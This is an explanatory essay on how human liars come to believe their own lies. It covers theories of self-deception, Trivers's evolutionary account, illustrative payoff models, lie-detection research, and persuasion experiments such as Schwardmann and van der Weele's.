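# How Deceivers Come to Believe Their Own Lies: Psychological Theories and Evidence

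## What it takes for a liar to believe the lie

People who mislead others sometimes end up believing what they said. Aristotle and Augustine both wrote about self-deception, and psychologists, economists and biologists have since proposed quite different processes by which a deceiver comes to share the false belief. People may weigh evidence to suit a conclusion they want, adjust a belief to fit something they have already said, or work out their own opinion by listening to themselves argue for it. A story may also replace their memory of what happened. More recently, researchers have asked whether anything comparable happens in language models, computer programs that generate text and then process it as input.

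An example helps distinguish these processes. A salesperson sells a washing machine with a bad pump. She has read in the service log that only 60 of every 100 machines go their first year without a repair, but she tells customers that the machine is reliable and that the figure is 90 of every 100.

When she says this she is lying, because she believes it is false and says it so that the customer will believe it. The philosopher Van Leeuwen points out in *Self-deception* that, on this view of deception, a speaker who wholly believes what she tells people is not deceiving them. If the salesperson came to accept the figure of 90, she would still misinform customers in the same words, but she would no longer be lying.

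A belief is what a person takes to be true, whether or not she says it aloud, and it comes in degrees. Philosophers often ignore the degrees. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, uses "believes" for any confidence above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is convenient, but it hides small changes in confidence, and a liar's confidence may well change only a little.

Suppose that after a season on the shop floor the salesperson privately estimates the machine's true figure. If she thinks it is 60, she still knows the truth and doesn't believe her pitch. If she thinks it is 75, her belief has moved toward the claim. Or perhaps she can no longer recall what the log showed, and 90 comes to mind because she has said it four hundred times. In that case she cannot tell a figure she read from one she made up.

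People who discuss liars believing their own lies usually lump together drifting into the belief and forgetting the truth. Only the drift is a clear case of self-deception, which means holding a false or biased belief because of a motive, despite available evidence to the contrary. Forgetting needs no motive, and someone who has forgotten the evidence is no longer believing against it. But people can also set out to forget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an official who destroys the records of her illegal conduct and plants false diary entries, knowing that she will probably forget having done so. When investigators turn up a year later, she relies on the forged entries and sincerely concludes that she was not involved. She deceived herself on purpose without ever holding two contradictory beliefs at the same time. Most real cases are much quicker,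 as when a scholar reads a rejection letter full of sound criticism and goes on thinking the article excellent.

So far the lie has come before the belief, but the order can be reversed. The salesperson might learn on Monday that she will earn commission on this machine, read the log with that in mind, decide that most of the repairs were the customers' own fault, and face her first customer on Tuesday already thinking 85. She then persuades without lying. The biologist Robert Trivers built an evolutionary theory on this kind of biased belief, since people who believe their own claims show fewer signs of deceit. Hannah Arendt described both orders in a 1971 article on the Pentagon Papers in The New York Review of Books. She wrote that a successful liar is likely to "end by believing his own lies", while the officials "started with self-deception".

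### Lying to oneself

When a salesperson hides a machine's breakdowns from a customer, she knows the truth and he does not. If she deceives herself instead, two problems arise. As deceiver she must believe that the machine is unreliable, and as victim she must believe that it is reliable, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold both beliefs at once. Philosophers call this the static paradox. The dynamic paradox is that to fool herself on purpose, she must know what she is doing, and a trick should not work on someone who knows how it is done. A minority of philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible.

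In *Self-deception*, the psychologists Gur and Sackeim (1979) defined a self-deceived person as someone who holds two contradictory beliefs at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware. They tested this with voice recordings, because most people dislike the sound of their own voice. Sixty undergraduates listened to fragments of speech and said whose voice they heard, while Gur and Sackeim recorded their galvanic skin response, a change in how well the skin conducts electricity that accompanies arousal. When participants failed to recognise themselves, their skin often reacted as though they had. In a further experiment, also with 60 undergraduates, Gur and Sackeim first led people to succeed or fail at a task. Those who had failed disowned their own voice more often, while those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's voices. Gur and Sackeim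 took this as a sign that the errors were motivated. Similarly, the salesperson might sincerely say "reliable" while her palms sweat.

Mele objects that sweating at the sound of one's own voice is not the same as believing the voice is one's own. The body may react to the voice at a lower threshold than the mind needs to recognise it. He also points out that Douglas and Gibbins got similar results with the voices of acquaintances, which people have little reason to avoid recognising. Sackeim and Gur accused their critics of a logical error and offered more evidence about motive. In *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985), Gibbins and Douglas maintained that the data do not require self-deception, and they seem to be right. The success-and-failure result fits a motive, but it could also occur because people who have just failed become more hesitant to claim anything, including that a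 voice is theirs.

*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes a neurological case that comes closer to what Gur and Sackeim needed. A stroke had left a patient apparently unaware of the left side of space. When researchers asked him whether a target was present, he denied targets on his left much faster than he said "no" when there was no target, because he searched only when there was none. His speed showed that he had noticed the targets he denied. The case doesn't show whether healthy people who tell lies are ever in a similar condition.

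Mele's own answer drops the inner lie altogether. He argues that the following conditions are enough for a person to be self-deceived in acquiring a belief:

- The belief is false.
- The person treats the relevant evidence in a biased way because of a motive.
- This biased treatment causes the belief, and in the normal way, not through some freak chain of events.
- The evidence the person has favours the opposite belief.

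These conditions don't require a person to know the truth first or intend to hide it. The salesperson who blames the customers for the repairs meets all of them, and she never tells herself anything she disbelieves.

Critics reply that this leaves out the strain one sees in self-deceived people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ellen, a student who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results and feels a flash of dread when she ignores her teacher's emails. She seems to know that she is doing badly. Mele answers that a suspicion would explain all this just as well. Someone can believe that the machine is reliable but avoid the service log because they think there is a real chance that it is not. Some critics think suspicion is too weak to explain people whose conduct flatly contradicts their words. Mele's defenders reply that a person who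 knows the truth and merely avoids thinking about it is not deceived.

This dispute bears on liars because Mele designed his account for people who never face the truth, and a liar, by definition, has faced it. But the static paradox arises only if the liar still holds the true belief when she forms the false one. A salesperson who goes from 60 to 75 to 85 has replaced one belief with another, which is not paradoxical, though the reason for the change still needs explaining.

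The dynamic paradox is harder to dismiss because of an experiment that George Quattrone and Amos Tversky published in 1984. Participants kept a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The experimenters then told some of them that people with healthy hearts tolerate cold better, and told others that they tolerate it worse. After a minute on an exercise bike, everyone repeated the test. Most people's tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told went with a healthy heart, and most denied having tried to shift it. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the deniers unconsciously believed they had tried. Mele thinks that a motive can produce the shift without the person believing at any level that she is doing it on purpose. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that whatever caused the shift had to register both the natural limit and the faked one, and so created evidence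 as well as biasing how it was interpreted. Registering two quantities is not the same as holding two beliefs, so Mele's position survives, but it requires that a motive can track both limits and adjust behaviour to fit them.

Their own model divides belief into three kinds. Deep belief drives what a person does and says, but she cannot inspect it. Stated belief is what she says, and experienced belief is how convinced she feels after saying it. If she takes her own words at face value, she deceives herself. Even if she sees through them, she may be unable to stop, because optimistic and pessimistic statements do not affect her equally. A salesperson may get little reassurance from saying "the machine is fine", but saying "the machine is bad" would convince her that it is. So she can keep up the pretense even when she is its only audience.

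### Telling a changed belief from a pose

Liars may repeat their lies to researchers, so asking them what they believe is the easiest method but not a conclusive one. A salesperson who has told forty customers that a machine is reliable may tell a researcher the same thing out of habit or to avoid looking like a liar. Making the questionnaire anonymous and hiding its link to the sales pitch reduce this doubt but do not remove it.

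Incentivised belief elicitation makes it cost money to pretend to believe a lie. In one common version, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a researcher picks one of last year's machines at random, and the salesperson wins $20 if it went the year without a repair. Before anyone checks the repair record, she states the percentage chance of winning at which she would value a lottery ticket for the same $20 as much as the bet on the machine. A computer then draws a number between 0 and 100. If the draw is higher than her number, she gets a lottery ticket with the drawn chance of winning. Otherwise she keeps the bet on the machine.

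Suppose she privately thinks 60 and answers 60. If the computer draws 75, she trades a 60% chance for a 75% chance, worth $15 on average instead of $12. If she sticks to her pitch and answers 90, the same draw leaves her with the bet on the machine, which she herself gives a 60% chance, so she loses $3 on average. She gains nothing in return, because any draw below 60 or above 90 leads to the same result with either answer. Understating her belief would hurt her in the same way. Her taste for risk does not matter, because every option is a chance at the same prize.

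If her belief has really drifted to 80, she answers 80 and loses money without knowing it, which is how researchers tell her from a bluffer. The method's weakness is that the penalty is small. Answering 90 while believing 60 costs her 90 cents on average over all possible draws, and plenty of people would pay that to avoid an embarrassing admission.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec found that people give up small sums of money even when they have only themselves to impress. They had 85 Princeton students sort 100 Korean characters, which the students could not read, into "male-like" and "female-like". Each answer that matched the majority view of an earlier group earned 2 cents. The students then sorted the same characters in a new order, but this time they first guessed the sex of each one before it appeared, again for 2 cents. A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character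 could admit the miss or decide that it looked male after all. Deciding that it looked male could not make her guess any more accurate, and it would probably lose her money on the sorting.

When a $40 bonus for the top three students depended on guessing well, students reversed their original verdict to agree with their guess in 23.4% of trials. They reversed a verdict that their guess had supported in only 8.6%, which measures how often they simply wavered. When the bonus depended on sorting well, the figures were 18.3% and 11.7%, so the gap was under 7 points instead of about 15.

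The model gives a threshold for the extreme case, a person who is certain that her guess was wrong but always stands by her guesses. Let *c* be the value of sorting correctly, *a* the value of having guessed correctly, and λ the weight she gives to good news. If she stands by the guess, she loses *c* but can still believe that the guess had a 50% chance of being right. Admitting the error would reduce that chance to zero, so standing by the guess gains her λ × *a* × 0.5. She does so whenever λ is greater than 2*c*/*a*, so a larger reward for guessing correctly, or a smaller one for sorting correctly, should produce more self-deception. The results are consistent with this prediction but not conclusive, because a bonus for sorting well also gives people a reason to look harder at the characters, and attention alone could account for some of the difference.

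In a memory test, researchers wait days or weeks and then ask the salesperson what the log showed, not what she told people. If she still recalls 40 repairs in 100, the pitch has not changed her memory. If her answer has moved toward 10, and further than the answers of people who read the same log but never sold a machine, her memory or her belief has changed. Asking where she got the figure helps identify someone who has lost track of its source. A wrong answer can still mislead, because a person who cannot remember a number tends to rebuild it from what she now thinks, and the test then measures her belief rather than her memory.

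One test of whether people believe in what they sell is whether they buy it themselves, since behaviour may be the hardest thing to fake for long. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that Canadian financial advisers typically invested their own money just as they advised their clients to. They traded frequently, chased past returns and preferred expensive, actively managed funds, and their net returns of about minus 3% a year were similar to their clients'. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress, which is strong evidence that they were sincere. The study does not show that selling made them sincere, since the industry may attract people who already invest that way.

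To test whether persuading others changes what people believe, researchers randomly assign some people to persuade and others not to, then compare the two groups. They often report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If people who had pitched the machine put it at 66 on average, people who had only read the log put it at 60, and the standard deviation was 20, then *d* would be 6/20, or 0.3. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a *d* of 0.3 and answers that follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen pitcher would name a higher figure than a randomly chosen reader about 58% of the time. The pitchers' average could be 66 because everyone drifted by six points, or because one in five came to accept 90 while the other four still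 knew the truth.

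## The evolutionary account: self-deception as an aid to deceiving others

If persuading others does shift people's own beliefs, it seems to leave them worse informed, as when a salesperson starts to believe her pitch. Yet one would expect natural selection to favour people who see the world accurately. Robert Trivers offered an explanation in 1976, in a single sentence of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. He reasoned that if deceit is basic to animal communication, natural selection will favour animals that can spot it. This will in turn favour a degree of self-deception, which keeps some facts and motives unconscious so that they don't give the deceiver away through "the subtle signs of self-knowledge". The psychologist Steven Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, suggested that no other sentence in the social sciences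 may hold so much insight for its length.

Much animal deceit involves no beliefs. A harmless hoverfly looks like a wasp, so birds leave it alone. Birds that can tell the two apart get an extra meal, so hoverflies that look more like wasps survive more often. A human liar, unlike a hoverfly, knows the truth, and this knowledge may give her away through her voice, face or choice of words. One way to remove this risk is to lose the knowledge.

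In 2011 Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel set out the theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, published in Behavioral and Brain Sciences. They argue that lying produces cues. A liar may be nervous about being caught, look stiff because she is trying to hide her nerves, or hesitate because she is thinking hard. Being fooled is harmful, so listeners who notice such cues do better, and over many generations people should become good at noticing them. A speaker who believes what she says has nothing to hide, so she gives off fewer cues and more people believe her.

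Von Hippel and Trivers claimed several other gains. Believing saves effort, because the salesperson no longer has to keep track of both what is in the service log and what she told the customer. There is decent evidence that lying takes effort. People report that it is harder than telling the truth, and brain-imaging studies find more activity in regions associated with cognitive control. Believing may also soften the punishment. If the pump fails in March, a customer who thinks the salesperson made an honest mistake will probably be less angry than one who thinks she lied. Finally, people who overrate themselves show more confidence, which helps them win over partners, employers and allies. This benefit doesn't depend on any particular lie.

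Von Hippel and Trivers explained how one person can be both deceiver and deceived by pointing to divisions within the mind, such as the one between conscious and unconscious memories. They also allowed for simpler means, such as a biased search for evidence. A salesperson who stops reading a service log after the first encouraging page can deceive themselves without storing the truth unconsciously.

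### When believing pays

A small illustrative payoff model, with invented figures, makes the argument easier to check. Natural selection depends on surviving offspring, but the model uses dollars because they are easier to follow.

Suppose the salesperson makes a false claim to a customer. If he accepts it she gains *G*, and if he catches her out she loses *L*. When she knows that the claim is false, he catches her with probability *d*. (Here *d* stands for detection and has nothing to do with the effect size in the previous section.) On average she makes

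(1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*

If she believes the claim, the customer catches her out with probability *d*′, and she then loses *L*′. She also pays *K*, the cost of holding a false belief. On average she makes

(1 − *d*′)*G* − *d*′*L*′ − *K*

Believing is therefore better than knowing when

(*d* − *d*′)(*G* + *L*) + *d*′(*L* − *L*′) > *K*

The left-hand side has two parts. The first comes from customers who would have caught the knowing liar but accept the same claim from a believer. With each of them, she gains *G* instead of losing *L*, a difference of *G* + *L*. The second comes from customers who catch her either way, with whom she saves the difference between the punishment for lying and the punishment for an honest mistake.

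Suppose the commission is $100. A customer who catches her lying costs her $200 in refunds and trouble with her manager, and one who catches an honest mistake costs her $150. If customers catch the knowing liar 30% of the time and the believer 20% of the time, the knowing liar makes an average of $10 per pitch and the believer makes $50 before subtracting *K*, the cost of the false belief. The first part of the formula is 0.10 × $300, or $30, and the second is 0.20 × $50, or $10, so she makes more by believing if *K* is less than $40 per pitch.

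Now suppose that belief doesn't change her manner, so customers catch her 30% of the time whatever she thinks. The first part of the benefit disappears, leaving only the lighter punishment, worth 0.30 × $50, or $15. If customers are just as angry about an honest mistake, that benefit disappears too, and believing brings her only the cost *K*. So if *d* equals *d*′, Trivers's original argument from cues no longer supports self-deception, though the argument from punishment still might. The model leaves out saved effort and a more confident manner, which would also count in favour of belief.

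The size of *K* depends on what else the belief affects. If the salesperson believes the machine is reliable, she may buy one for her own flat and end up with a flooded kitchen. But she buys a machine only once and can repeat the pitch hundreds of times, so a $500 mistake spread over four hundred customers costs her $1.25 per pitch. On this reasoning, self-deception should benefit people most when they make the same claim repeatedly, and least when they tell a single lie about something that matters a great deal to their own lives.

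The model compares lying with believing the false claim, but the salesperson could also tell the truth. Honesty may be better than both, even when believing the claim is better than lying.

The model also compares a person who knows the truth with one who believes the falsehood, but it does not show how the first becomes the second. The psychologist Aldert Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, made the related objection that self-deception can hardly make people better liars if believing their own stories means they are no longer lying. But the payoffs are the same whatever the act is called. The theory offers a reason why a tendency to believe one's own claims might have spread.

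### How often people catch lies

The theory assumes that listeners can spot liars, since otherwise speakers would have little to gain by believing their own lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

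The people who score best at detecting lies may just be lucky. In an analysis that Science News reported in *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo found that the best individual scores, at about 75%, were no higher than guessing could have produced. When thousands of people judge a handful of statements each, a few will do very well by chance. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

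These results are a serious problem for the theory, but the payoff from self-deception depends on the gap between how often listeners reject lies and how often they reject sincere statements, not directly on the 54% figure. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive. If believing her claim made the salesperson look exactly like an honest speaker, customers who behaved like the judges would reject it 39% of the time instead of 47%. With the stakes above, that 8-point gap is worth 0.08 × $300, or $24 per pitch, which is not trivial.

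This estimate is probably too high. The judges knew they were supposed to pick out lies, while most customers aren't looking for them. If customers were only a quarter as suspicious of both kinds of speaker, the gap would shrink to 2 points and the gain to $6. The calculation also assumes that a speaker who believes the lie shows no sign of deceit.

People may be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there is little to see. In *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared the behaviour that makes people seem deceptive with the behaviour that actually accompanies lying. The two matched fairly closely, so Hartwig and Bond concluded that accuracy is low mainly because the cues are weak. An earlier meta-analysis led by Bella DePaulo examined 158 possible cues and found that most had no connection with lying and the rest generally had a weak one.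 This is a bigger problem for Trivers's theory than listeners looking for the wrong signs would be, because liars who show few signs of lying gain little from self-deception that hides them.

Von Hippel and Trivers anticipated the objection. They argued that laboratory studies understate how well people detect lies, because the judges are usually watching strangers who have little to lose and cannot ask them questions. In everyday life, people often deal with someone they know over something that matters. Vrij answered that they had given no evidence that people are good at detecting lies, that existing research contradicts them, and that their reasons for setting that research aside were unconvincing.

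Vrij seems to have the stronger argument here. Bond and DePaulo found that people who badly want to be believed look more deceptive, whether or not they are telling the truth. A salesperson who sincerely believes her pitch and needs the commission may look just as shifty as one who is lying. So higher stakes may well raise *d* and *d*′ together without changing the gap between them. Conversation doesn't obviously help either, since Bond and DePaulo also found that people tend to regard the person they are talking to as honest.

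In most of these experiments, the experimenter had asked the speakers to lie a few minutes earlier, so they knew what was true. Judges mostly failed to catch them anyway, which suggests that lies can be hard to detect without self-deception. A defender might argue that the theory predicts low detection rates, because if self-deception has been working for a hundred thousand years, there should be few cues left to find. But that would explain these results only if the speakers had deceived themselves.

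The point about familiarity is the most promising of the three, because the laboratory studies mostly leave it out. A husband may know that his wife talks faster when she is hiding something, and a study that averages results over strangers would miss this. But people who know each other also have other ways of catching lies.

### Listeners who check the facts

Instead of studying the salesperson's face, a customer can ask a neighbour who owns the machine, look up the repair record or wait until March. These checks expose a false claim whether or not the speaker believes it.

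The payoff model can include them. Let *c* be the chance that the customer checks and finds out the truth. If he doesn't, he relies on her manner, which gives a knowing liar away 30% of the time and a believer 20% of the time. When *c* is 0, the figures are the ones used above and the gap is 10 points. When *c* is 50%, he catches the liar 65% of the time and the believer 60%, a gap of 5 points. When *c* is 90%, the figures are 93% and 92%. Believing the lie then barely lowers her chance of being caught, and the first part of the formula drops from $30 to $3.

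The second part, the gain from milder punishment for honest mistakes, instead grows when customers catch almost everyone, rising from $10 to $46 in the example. But a customer who has just read the repair record will probably ask why the salesperson hadn't read it, and "I never looked" is a weak excuse from someone whose job is selling the machine. If he treats her negligence as harshly as a lie, the $46 disappears. In any case, with checking this common and the stakes unchanged, both the liar and the believer lose money on average and would do better to tell the truth.

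This weakens the reply about familiarity. Friends and relatives may catch more lies than strangers do, but if that is because they share acquaintances and remember what happened last time, their higher rate of detection is no reason to believe one's own claims. The theory requires that people be good at detecting lies from a speaker's manner. Under questioning, self-deception would help only partly. A liar has to invent details and keep them consistent, and believing the story would spare her some of that work. But a sincere speaker with a false story will still contradict the facts when the questions become specific enough.

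Hugo Mercier (2011) argues in *Self-deception: Adaptation or by-product?* that biased beliefs can even hinder persuasion. Someone whose beliefs are systematically wrong may have trouble getting her message across, and lies she can no longer control can do more severe damage to her relationships. A knowing liar can tell a tourist that a machine never breaks down and keep quiet in front of a plumber, whereas someone who believes the claim will repeat it to both.

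Listeners may also adapt to sincerity itself. If self-deception were common and worked well, a confident and honest manner would be weaker evidence that a claim is true, and listeners would benefit from giving it less weight. The arms race would then continue, with listeners relying more on records and reputations and less on demeanor. Von Hippel and Trivers's account requires sincerity to remain persuasive even though many sincere people are wrong. This is possible if most sincere claims are still true, but that condition limits how common useful self-deception can become.

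### Belief without an audience

Some critics think the theory overstates the role of deceiving others. In *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, Louisa Egan (2011) suggested that self-deceptive processes may have evolved because they benefit the individual in other ways. An optimist may try harder or recover more quickly from a failure. If so, liars might come to believe their lies because the belief is encouraging, rather than because it makes them more convincing.

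Pinker argues for the opposite conclusion. He holds that the theory works only when there is an audience that can detect deception, and that psychologists are wrong to use it to explain private optimism, because biasing a belief is a clumsy way to change behaviour. Someone who regularly dresses too warmly would do best to put on a sweater at 60 degrees instead of 65. She could get the same result by altering the thermometer to read 5 degrees too high, but then, when it shows 35 degrees and the real temperature is 30, she will leave her potted plants outside and they will die.

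Pinker applies this to risk. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth taking, for example because it would bring a profit of $3 for every $1 at stake, which makes it a good bet at any chance above 25%. A mind that acts only when it thinks the odds are better than 50% has to delude itself that the chance is 70% before it will take the bet. A mind that acts whenever the chance is above 30% takes the same bet while seeing the true figure. But the deluded mind will use 70% for everything else, including how much money to keep in reserve in case the venture fails. He sees no reason why natural selection would favour it.

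An audience can notice a salesperson's trembling voice, but it cannot see the rule by which she decides whether to make a pitch, and changing that rule would not steady her voice. If her knowledge of the truth produces such cues, only a change in what she knows will remove them. This is the strongest argument for connecting self-deception with deceit. However, the whole advantage depends on the size of the cues, and the evidence is weakest on that point.

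McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, were slightly more favourable to private illusions. They looked for false beliefs that evolution had designed and not merely tolerated. Such a belief had to be regularly useful in itself, and it could not be just a cautious policy of acting as if something were true. This second condition excludes the same cases as Pinker's thermometer. The only candidate that passed was positive illusions, people's tendency to think somewhat too well of themselves and their prospects. McKay and Dennett therefore agree with Pinker on what has to be shown, but disagree with him about whether positive illusions show it.

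People may also have a private motive to believe their own lies, because lying feels bad. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, criticised von Hippel and Trivers for ignoring the moral discomfort that liars feel. The payoff model could include this discomfort as a term *M*, added to the left-hand side because a believer avoids it. Someone who would give $20 per pitch to avoid feeling like a cheat then has a reason to believe the pitch even if customers never notice anything. This is plausible as an account of a person's motives but incomplete as an account of evolution, because guilt affects natural selection only if it changes what people do, for example by making them give up a profitable trade.

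Some self-deceivers repeat assurances almost as a ritual, often without fully believing them. Trivers's theory has trouble explaining these people, because their doubts should show and make them less credible. The self-signalling model from the previous section explains them more easily because it doesn't require speakers to convince anyone, including themselves.

Pinker also argued that a system deceives itself only if it holds both an accurate and an inaccurate representation, and the part with the accurate one controls what the other part learns. A badly calibrated thermostat is wrong, but it does not deceive itself. He applied this standard to a 2008 experiment by Epley and Whitchurch that is often cited as evidence of self-deception. Participants tended to pick out as their own photograph a version that had been blended with a more attractive face. Pinker asked whether there was any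 sign that the brain stored an accurate picture of the face, or that anything was suppressing it.

In their response, *Reflections on self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers denied that two representations are necessary. They grouped the commentaries into ten questions, including this one, and concluded that none required major changes to the theory. They argued that a person can deceive herself just by avoiding unwelcome information, much as she can deceive someone else by leaving it out. This fits Mele's account, which also doesn't require a hidden true belief, and many convenient errors surely arise this way.

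But the choice affects the payoffs. If the salesperson keeps an accurate copy of the facts somewhere, it can stop her from buying the machine herself, which keeps *K* small. The copy may also give her away, as Gur and Sackeim thought people's skin responses did in the voice experiments. If she keeps no copy, it can't give her away, but she suffers the full consequences of being wrong. Von Hippel and Trivers count both cases as self-deception, so evidence for one is not much evidence for the other.

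### Adaptation or by-product

Even if believing one's own claims helps to persuade people, it may not have evolved for that purpose. In *The Spandrels of Self-Deception* (2007), Van Leeuwen argues that the capacity is a by-product of other mental traits. In architecture, a spandrel is the roughly triangular space left over when a builder sets a dome on arches. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the term for biological features that exist only because of how other features fit together. Van Leeuwen adds that the traits behind self-deception are rational. For example, nobody can think about everything at once, so people need to be able to put a subject aside. The ability that lets a salesperson put aside a family quarrel while she serves a customer also lets her put aside the service log.

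Mercier thinks the biases von Hippel and Trivers describe come from a natural tendency to think well of oneself, the habit of looking for reasons that support what one already thinks, and people's lack of access to their own unconscious minds. All three can be explained without appealing to an evolutionary history of lie detection.

Van Leeuwen also argues that self-deception is a poor candidate for an adaptation because the self-deceiver loses the truth, which is useful. Supporters of the theory have replied that the loss might be temporary. The truth could drop out of conscious memory while the person is deceiving someone and come back when she needs it. This would reduce *K* a great deal, because the salesperson would believe in the machine during the pitch and remember the log when she went to buy one for herself. But she would have to lose the truth again for every customer. The suggestion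 is at least testable, since it implies that beliefs should become more accurate once the need to persuade has passed, and that people should deceive themselves more when they face a large audience or one that is good at catching lies.

On the by-product view, people reach flattering conclusions because they like them, so they should do this whether or not there is anyone to convince. If self-deception is for persuading others, people who have to make a case should end up with more distorted beliefs than people with the same information and no audience. The distortion should also favor the case they have to make, even when that case is unflattering. For example, a salesperson whose job was to talk customers out of a good machine should come to think badly of it.

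Such a result would support von Hippel and Trivers's claim about what self-deception does more strongly than their claim about how it evolved. People might instead have learned, over years of arguing with parents and employers, that they are more convincing when they believe what they are saying. The prediction about audiences is the part of the theory that researchers can test in a laboratory, and economists and psychologists have since done so by paying people to persuade others.

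## Experiments on people who stand to gain by persuading others

When von Hippel and Trivers set out their theory in 2011, they acknowledged that nobody had yet examined whether people deceive themselves more when they are trying to deceive someone else. The economists van der Weele and Schwardmann write in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser* that they each began designing a test in response, working separately until they joined forces at a colleague's suggestion. Their main difficulty was finding out what people truly believe, so they had people bet on themselves in private.

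### Beliefs before the pitch

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave 288 participants in a Munich laboratory ten minutes to solve 15 Raven matrices, intelligence-test puzzles that involve completing a pattern. A computer sorted the participants into anonymous groups of four, and the two best scorers in each group earned €2, but nobody learned their rank until the end of the experiment.

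Half of them then learned that they would soon meet "employers" face to face, and could win €15 by convincing the employers that they had been in the top two of their group. The other half heard nothing about interviews. Everyone then privately stated the probability that they were in the top two, using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak bet from the first section, with a prize of €3. So the experiment measured belief after the first half knew they would have to persuade someone, but before they had tried.

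The contestants put their chances at 62.0% on average and the others at 57.8%, a gap of 4.2 points (*d* = 0.23). If the news had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in twenty.

Half of the participants were in the top two, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. People with nobody to persuade overestimated by almost 8 points, and being told about the interviews added about half that amount. Roughly two thirds of the contestants' overconfidence therefore had nothing to do with the interviews, as one would expect if people simply like to think well of themselves. A defender of Trivers could answer that the uninformed group was overconfident out of habit, after years of persuading people. That may be true, but this experiment can't test it.

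The gap's statistical significance also depended on one person in the uninformed group, who had estimated a 5% chance of being in the top two. Without this person, the gap no longer reaches the usual threshold. Schwardmann and van der Weele pointed out that this person was in fact not in the top two, and that their theory predicts fewer such realists among people with a reason to persuade.

A second experiment with 400 people gave stronger evidence. The 100 people who knew about the interviews when they placed their bets averaged 60.8%, and the 300 who did not averaged 54.4%. This gap of 6.4 points (*d* = 0.32) is much harder to attribute to luck, although the group sizes were less balanced than in the first experiment. Across both experiments, with 688 participants, the gap was about 6 points, with a plausible range from 3 to 9. Schwardmann and van der Weele's 2017 working paper, which has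 the same title, gives the second experiment's gap as 5 points because it adjusts for differences in test scores.

Bets like this usually carry only a small penalty for pretending, and that weakness was severe here. With €3 at stake, overstating by 6 points cost about half a cent on average, and overstating by 20 points cost 6 cents. A contestant might easily pay that much to avoid looking like a liar to the experimenter, the only person who would see both her private figure and what she told employers.

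To check this, Schwardmann and van der Weele asked the contestants in the second experiment for their beliefs again after the interviews, this time without paying for accuracy. Of the 200 contestants, 48 repeated the figure they had given their last employer, which marked them as the most likely to care about appearing consistent. The news of the interviews had not raised their earlier bets significantly more than it raised the other contestants' bets. But the estimated difference was 2.9 points, give or take about 14, so the true difference could be larger than the whole effect.

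The interviews give better evidence that contestants' private estimates were sincere. According to the working paper, most contestants exaggerated. Its figures imply that a contestant who privately gave herself a 60% chance told employers something like 74%. If contestants had reported private estimates just to look consistent, those estimates would have been much closer to what they told employers. It seems more likely that their beliefs really did rise by a few points and that they knowingly added the rest.

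### Why the news raised confidence

Schwardmann and van der Weele also wanted to know whether people became more confident in order to persuade. In the second experiment, participants estimated how likely employers had been to choose certain contestants from the first. Two of these contestants had been in the top two and had told employers 75%, but one privately believed 75% and the other only 35%. Participants who thought employers were more likely to choose the contestant who believed 75% were, in effect, assuming that sincerity makes the same words more convincing.

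Among participants who saw no advantage in sincerity, the news of the interviews raised confidence by only about half a point. The effect grew by about 1.6 points for every 10 points of advantage a participant saw, though this pattern fell just short of statistical significance. The published article reasonably describes the evidence as suggestive. Participants answered the questions about sincerity after the interviews, so those who had felt confident may have concluded from the experience that feeling confident helps.

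They found no sign that people raised their confidence to avoid guilt about lying, the motive that McKay and his co-authors had proposed. They measured reluctance to lie with an imaginary task in which a chief executive can earn money by misleading shareholders, and people who were more reluctant did not react more strongly to the news. But the estimate is so imprecise that guilt could still matter a good deal. They also found no evidence that contestants were simply savouring the thought of winning.

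Personality seems to have made some difference. When neither group knew about the interviews, the most assertive people were about 17 points more confident than the least assertive. Learning about the interviews raised the confidence of the least assertive by about 12.5 points but did not raise that of the most assertive. This pattern was again only marginally significant. One possible explanation is that some people are always as confident as they would be when trying to persuade someone, while others become more confident only when they need to persuade.

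### Choosing what to look at

The contestants in Munich had no new information to distort before they placed their first bet, but most people who need to persuade someone can also decide what to find out. *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on this in which 600 Americans took a 30-question general-knowledge quiz online. Half of them then estimated their score and rank, and were paid for accuracy, before writing an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, for which they were paid according to the reviewers' ratings. The other half did these tasks in the reverse order. Nobody knew about the second task until they had finished the first.

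The people who began by persuading thought they had answered 23.2 questions correctly on average, and those who began by estimating thought 22.5. Their real scores were almost the same, at 23.8 and 23.9, so both groups underestimated their scores and the persuaders were closer to the truth. This is odd if the persuaders were deceiving themselves. They were less accurate about their rank, though. They believed they had beaten 73% of the other participants and the estimators believed they had beaten 70%, when the true average is necessarily about 50%.

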